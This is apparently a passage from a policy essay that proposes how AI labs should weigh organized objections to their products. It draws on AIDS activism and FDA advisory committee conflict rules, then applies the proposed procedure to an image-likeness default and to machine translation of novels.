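Self-interested outsiders have sometimes been right. In the 1980s, people with AIDS could rarely get an experimental drug outside a clinical trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took years to approve one. Activists, many of them in ACT UP, confronted officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, recalled in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that the rigid approach had suited other diseases but not HIV, "and the activists knew it".

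In 1987 the FDA set up ways for patients to get unapproved drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it introduced faster approval of some drugs for conditions such as AIDS. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, activists sped up approval by two or more years and persuaded federal agencies to put pattients' representatives on decision-making bodies.

Scholars disagree about why the activists succeeded. The sociologist Steven Epstein, who documented the campaign, stressed political activism. *Virtual diversity* argues that protest may have made scientists pay attention, but that the activists would have failed without learning enough science to propose workable alternatives to the trials they opposed. Both explanations apply to labs, since protest can get a meeting, but engineers need a detailed proposal to know what to build.

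The activists also had a reason to be accurate that most professions in the AI disputes lack. An activist with HIV who was wrong about a drug might take it and die, while a translator who is wrong about the quality of machine translation may keep her job if people believe her.

Even so, *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* cautions that early access did not necessarily give patients the best outcomes. Future patients needed good evidence about which drugs worked, but they could not join a demonstration.

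### Who sits on the drug regulator's committees

The FDA has more than 30 committees of outside experts, who often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug. The people who know a disease best have often worked for companies that make treatments for it. Members therefore declare their financial interests before a meeting, and the FDA excludes those with a conflict unless it grants a waiver. The FDA must publish each waiver and its reasons for granting it.

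*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, covers 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, and in 15 cases the member then dropped out or was excluded. It granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. In seven other cases it let members take part even though they might have appeared biased.

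*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared 1,379 members' votes with their declared interests. According to Milbank (2016), whose journal published the study, members with ties to only one firm showed a voting bias, but members with ties to several did not. An adviser who works for many companies has no single one to please, so a lab could choose clinicians or translators who also advise its rivals over those whom it alone pays.

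Strict rules may also leave seats empty. Congress capped waivers in 2007, and 35% of seats were vacant in fiscal 2008, according to FDA figures. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* suggested that lifting the cap, as Congress did in 2012, might make recruitment easier. Vacancies fell to 11% by 2016, but they had already fallen to 24% or less while the cap was in force, so the cap can't have been the only cause of the vacancies.

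The rules were weaker for people who speak for the public. The FDA has appointed patient representatives since 1991, in the wake of the AIDS protests. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had taken money from the maker of the drug under review, and often no one at the meeting mentioned the connection.

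Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes. Millman (2026) reported in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* that Kanter argued the question was reasonable, given how much some patient groups depend on industry money. The same question applies to the teachers' academy, which gets its budget from AI companies.

Members of the public can also speak at these meetings, and the FDA encourages but doesn't require them to declare conflicts. In an analysis that PharmaVoice described, 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of earlier studies, found mixed evidence that conflicts affected members' votes. But the odds of favourable testimony from speakers with a financial conflict were 3 to 6.1 times those of other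 speakers. If 60% of the other speakers favoured a drug, that would mean 82% to 90% of those with a conflict did. The drug companies may have picked people who already liked the drug, so the money did not necessarily change anyone's mind.

Financial rules also miss people who hold strong opinions for other reasons. In June 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported on the line-up for a panel about peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A month later the panel narrowly backed wider use of four of them, despite thin evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Whoever chooses the advisers can largely determine the advice, so a lab should let someone else pick some of its advisers.

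The FDA followed its advisory committees in most cases from 2010 to 2021 but asked them to vote less and less often, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval. An organization can stop consulting its advisers even if they remain independent.

### Public comment and the duty to reply

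American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and let anyone comment on it. Courts expect them to answer significant comments and may strike down a rule if an agency ignored a serious objection. An agency needs to answer each significant point once, however many people make it. Ten thousand copies of one union's letter therefore need one answer, as does a letter from a single retired subtitler who raises a new fact.

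In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter describe the legal scholar Steven Croley's argument that this procedure helps weaker groups most. Large companies would find out about an agency's plans anyway, whereas a small charity may depend on the public notice. They also cite Susan Yackee's finding that comments from state and local officials on transport rules can counterbalance those from business. But people can't comment on a proposal they have never heard of, and a court can enforce the duty to reply only if someone sues.

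Labs could announce planned defaults before launch as well as reply to objections. If Meta had published its planned default for Muse Image in June 2026, it would probably have heard the same objections before anyone used it to make a picture of a stranger. Labs worry about leaks, as OpenAI did before it launched Sora 2, but they could announce a default setting without revealing much about the model.

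### A procedure for labs

The following procedure combines these lessons with the theory of protest. A lab would start it when an organized group objects to a product.

1. **Sort the objection by kind of complaint:** use of a person's likeness, training, replacement, or poor and unsafe output. If one letter makes several complaints, handle each separately.
2. **Ask for a specific claim that somebody could check,** and what evidence would show it to be wrong. A small association may need money to gather evidence, and the lab should disclose any that it gives.
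3. **Seek evidence from people with no stake in the outcome,** and from people who would gain from the product. All of them should declare who pays them.
4. **Survey a random sample of the profession.** About 400 replies would put the result within five percentage points of the true figure, provided most of the people asked respond. An outside statistician should run it.
5. **Look for affected people who have no organization,** such as beginners, small clients and viewers. Moss and Carpenter mention a proposal that agencies employ "devil's advocates", and a lab could give one person the job of arguing for whoever is absent.
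6. **Decide separately from licensing talks,** with different staff. Otherwise a group may drop a sound objection to get a contract, or invent one to get a better price.
7. **Publish the decision and the reasons,** including answers to the points that the lab rejected. GAO criticized the FDA because it withdrew its public explanation of how it judged conflicts in 2019 and still had not replaced it.
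8. **Set a date to review the decision,** and state in advance what evidence would change it.

A survey takes weeks, which is too long if the product is doing irreversible harm. When a claim is quick to check and turns out to be true, the lab should pause the feature before finishing the other steps.

### First run: the default in Muse Image

Suppose Meta had applied this procedure on 9 July 2026, when SAG-AFTRA was demanding that Instagram users opt in before anyone could make AI images of them. The complaint was about the use of people's likenesses, and an employee could have checked it in minutes by typing a colleague's account name and seeing whether a picture appeared and whether the colleague was notified. Nobody can take back a fake picture once it has spread, so Meta would have paused the feature that day.

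The complaint isn't about acting, so Meta should then have surveyed Instagram users instead of actors. CAA's commercial interest in consent rules would not have mattered, since the facts would be the same if no talent agency existed. The people with no organization to represent them would include a woman whose former partner knows her account name.

The survey alone would not settle whether the feature should be opt-in or opt-out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 million of 100 million account holders object, and that only 5% of people ever change a setting. Under opt-out, strangers could still use the pictures of 28.5 million people who object. Under opt-in, the feature would leave out 66.5 million people who wouldn't have minded. Opt-in leaves out more people than opt-out exposes, but they lose only an amusing picture, while some of the people who object face a forged one. Meta could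 also leave out fewer willing people by sending account holders a request the first time someone tries to use their account, since most of those willing could then agree with one tap.

Under the procedure, the answer is clearly opt-in with a request. Meta instead removed the feature for everyone, including friends who would happily have agreed. SAG-AFTRA had also asked for this opt-in policy, and the union's self-interest does not make the policy wrong.

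It is unclear whether politicians should have to consent, because a minister could then veto a satirical picture of himself, and a survey can't measure how much satire is worth. Photos that someone has saved and uploaded are also hard to deal with, because Meta then has no account to send the consent request to.

### Second run: translators and replacement

Suppose a translators' association asks a lab to stop offering its model for translating novels, saying AI is destroying the profession. The lab asks for something checkable, and the association replies that publishers have cut commissions and moved translators to post-editing at half the rate, and that readers are getting worse books. If the association also objects to training on its members' translations, the lab would consider that separately.

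Library catalogues usually name the translators of books, so a statistician could use them to draw a random sample of translators, though it would leave out people who have not yet published anything. Publishers' invoices would provide a check on what translators remember. For the second claim, the lab could run the blind comparison of chapters suggested earlier for Harlequin's romances. The lab would also ask small presses which books they could publish only with machine translation.

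Suppose the results show that translators' income from books has fallen by 15%, that readers of romances notice no difference between human and machine translations, and that readers of literary novels prefer the human ones. The lab can act on some of these findings. It can stop advertising the model for literary fiction, publish the comparison so that publishers see what they would lose by using the model there, and repeat the survey in a year.

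The lab still doesn't know whether to withdraw the product. In the earlier invented example, readers saved £8 million and translators lost £5 million. Withdrawal would be right only if a pound lost by a translator mattered more than 1.6 times as much as a pound saved by a reader. Some people would accept that weighting and others would not, and no survey of translators or readers will measure the correct one.

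Withdrawal might also achieve little. If publishers moved four-fifths of the work to a rival's model, the translators would recover only £1 million of the £5 million.

### Who should decide

Some critics think that a company has no right to choose a figure like 1.6 and that elected legislatures should decide who bears such losses. Legislatures can bind every lab at once and tax the gains. They can also compensate translators, which a single lab can't do for long if its rivals pay nothing. Legislation is the best answer to replacement. But Stigler's theory of capture was about legislatures, and a publishers' lobby might do better there than translators or readers. Legislatures are also slow, and a lab has to choose a default on the day it launches. Until there is a law, the lab should choose carefully and publish its reasons, which legislators could then use.

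Others believe that only bargaining power protects workers. The disputes support them where large sums were at stake, since companies made expensive concessions only under the threat of a strike or a lawsuit. A lab can abandon its own procedure when the answer is inconvenient, whereas a union can take a broken contract to arbitration. A lab should therefore not use the procedure as an excuse for refusing to bargain. However, a union owes nothing to blind viewers or to beginners who have not joined, and most literary translators have no employer to strike against.

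A third group would leave the matter to markets. Stigler pointed out that travellers vote with their money when they choose between a train and a plane, while people who never travel have no vote. By the same reasoning, readers who care about good prose can pay for a human translation, and their spending shows how much they care. This depends on accurate labels, so that buyers know what they are getting. It doesn't work for likenesses, because the person in a fake picture is neither the buyer nor the seller. It also doesn't address translators' objection that a lab trained on their work without paying.

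A lab that accepts a limit alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so labs have a reason to adopt limits together. Competition law makes that risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The case concerns the pace of development, but a pact to keep translation tools off the market would raise a similar question because it would restrict what customers can buy. A joint ceiling on what labs pay for training texts would be worse, since it would hurt the translators it was meant to help. A shared technical method for recording consent should be easier to defend. Labs that want to go further would be safer asking for a law than agreeing privately.
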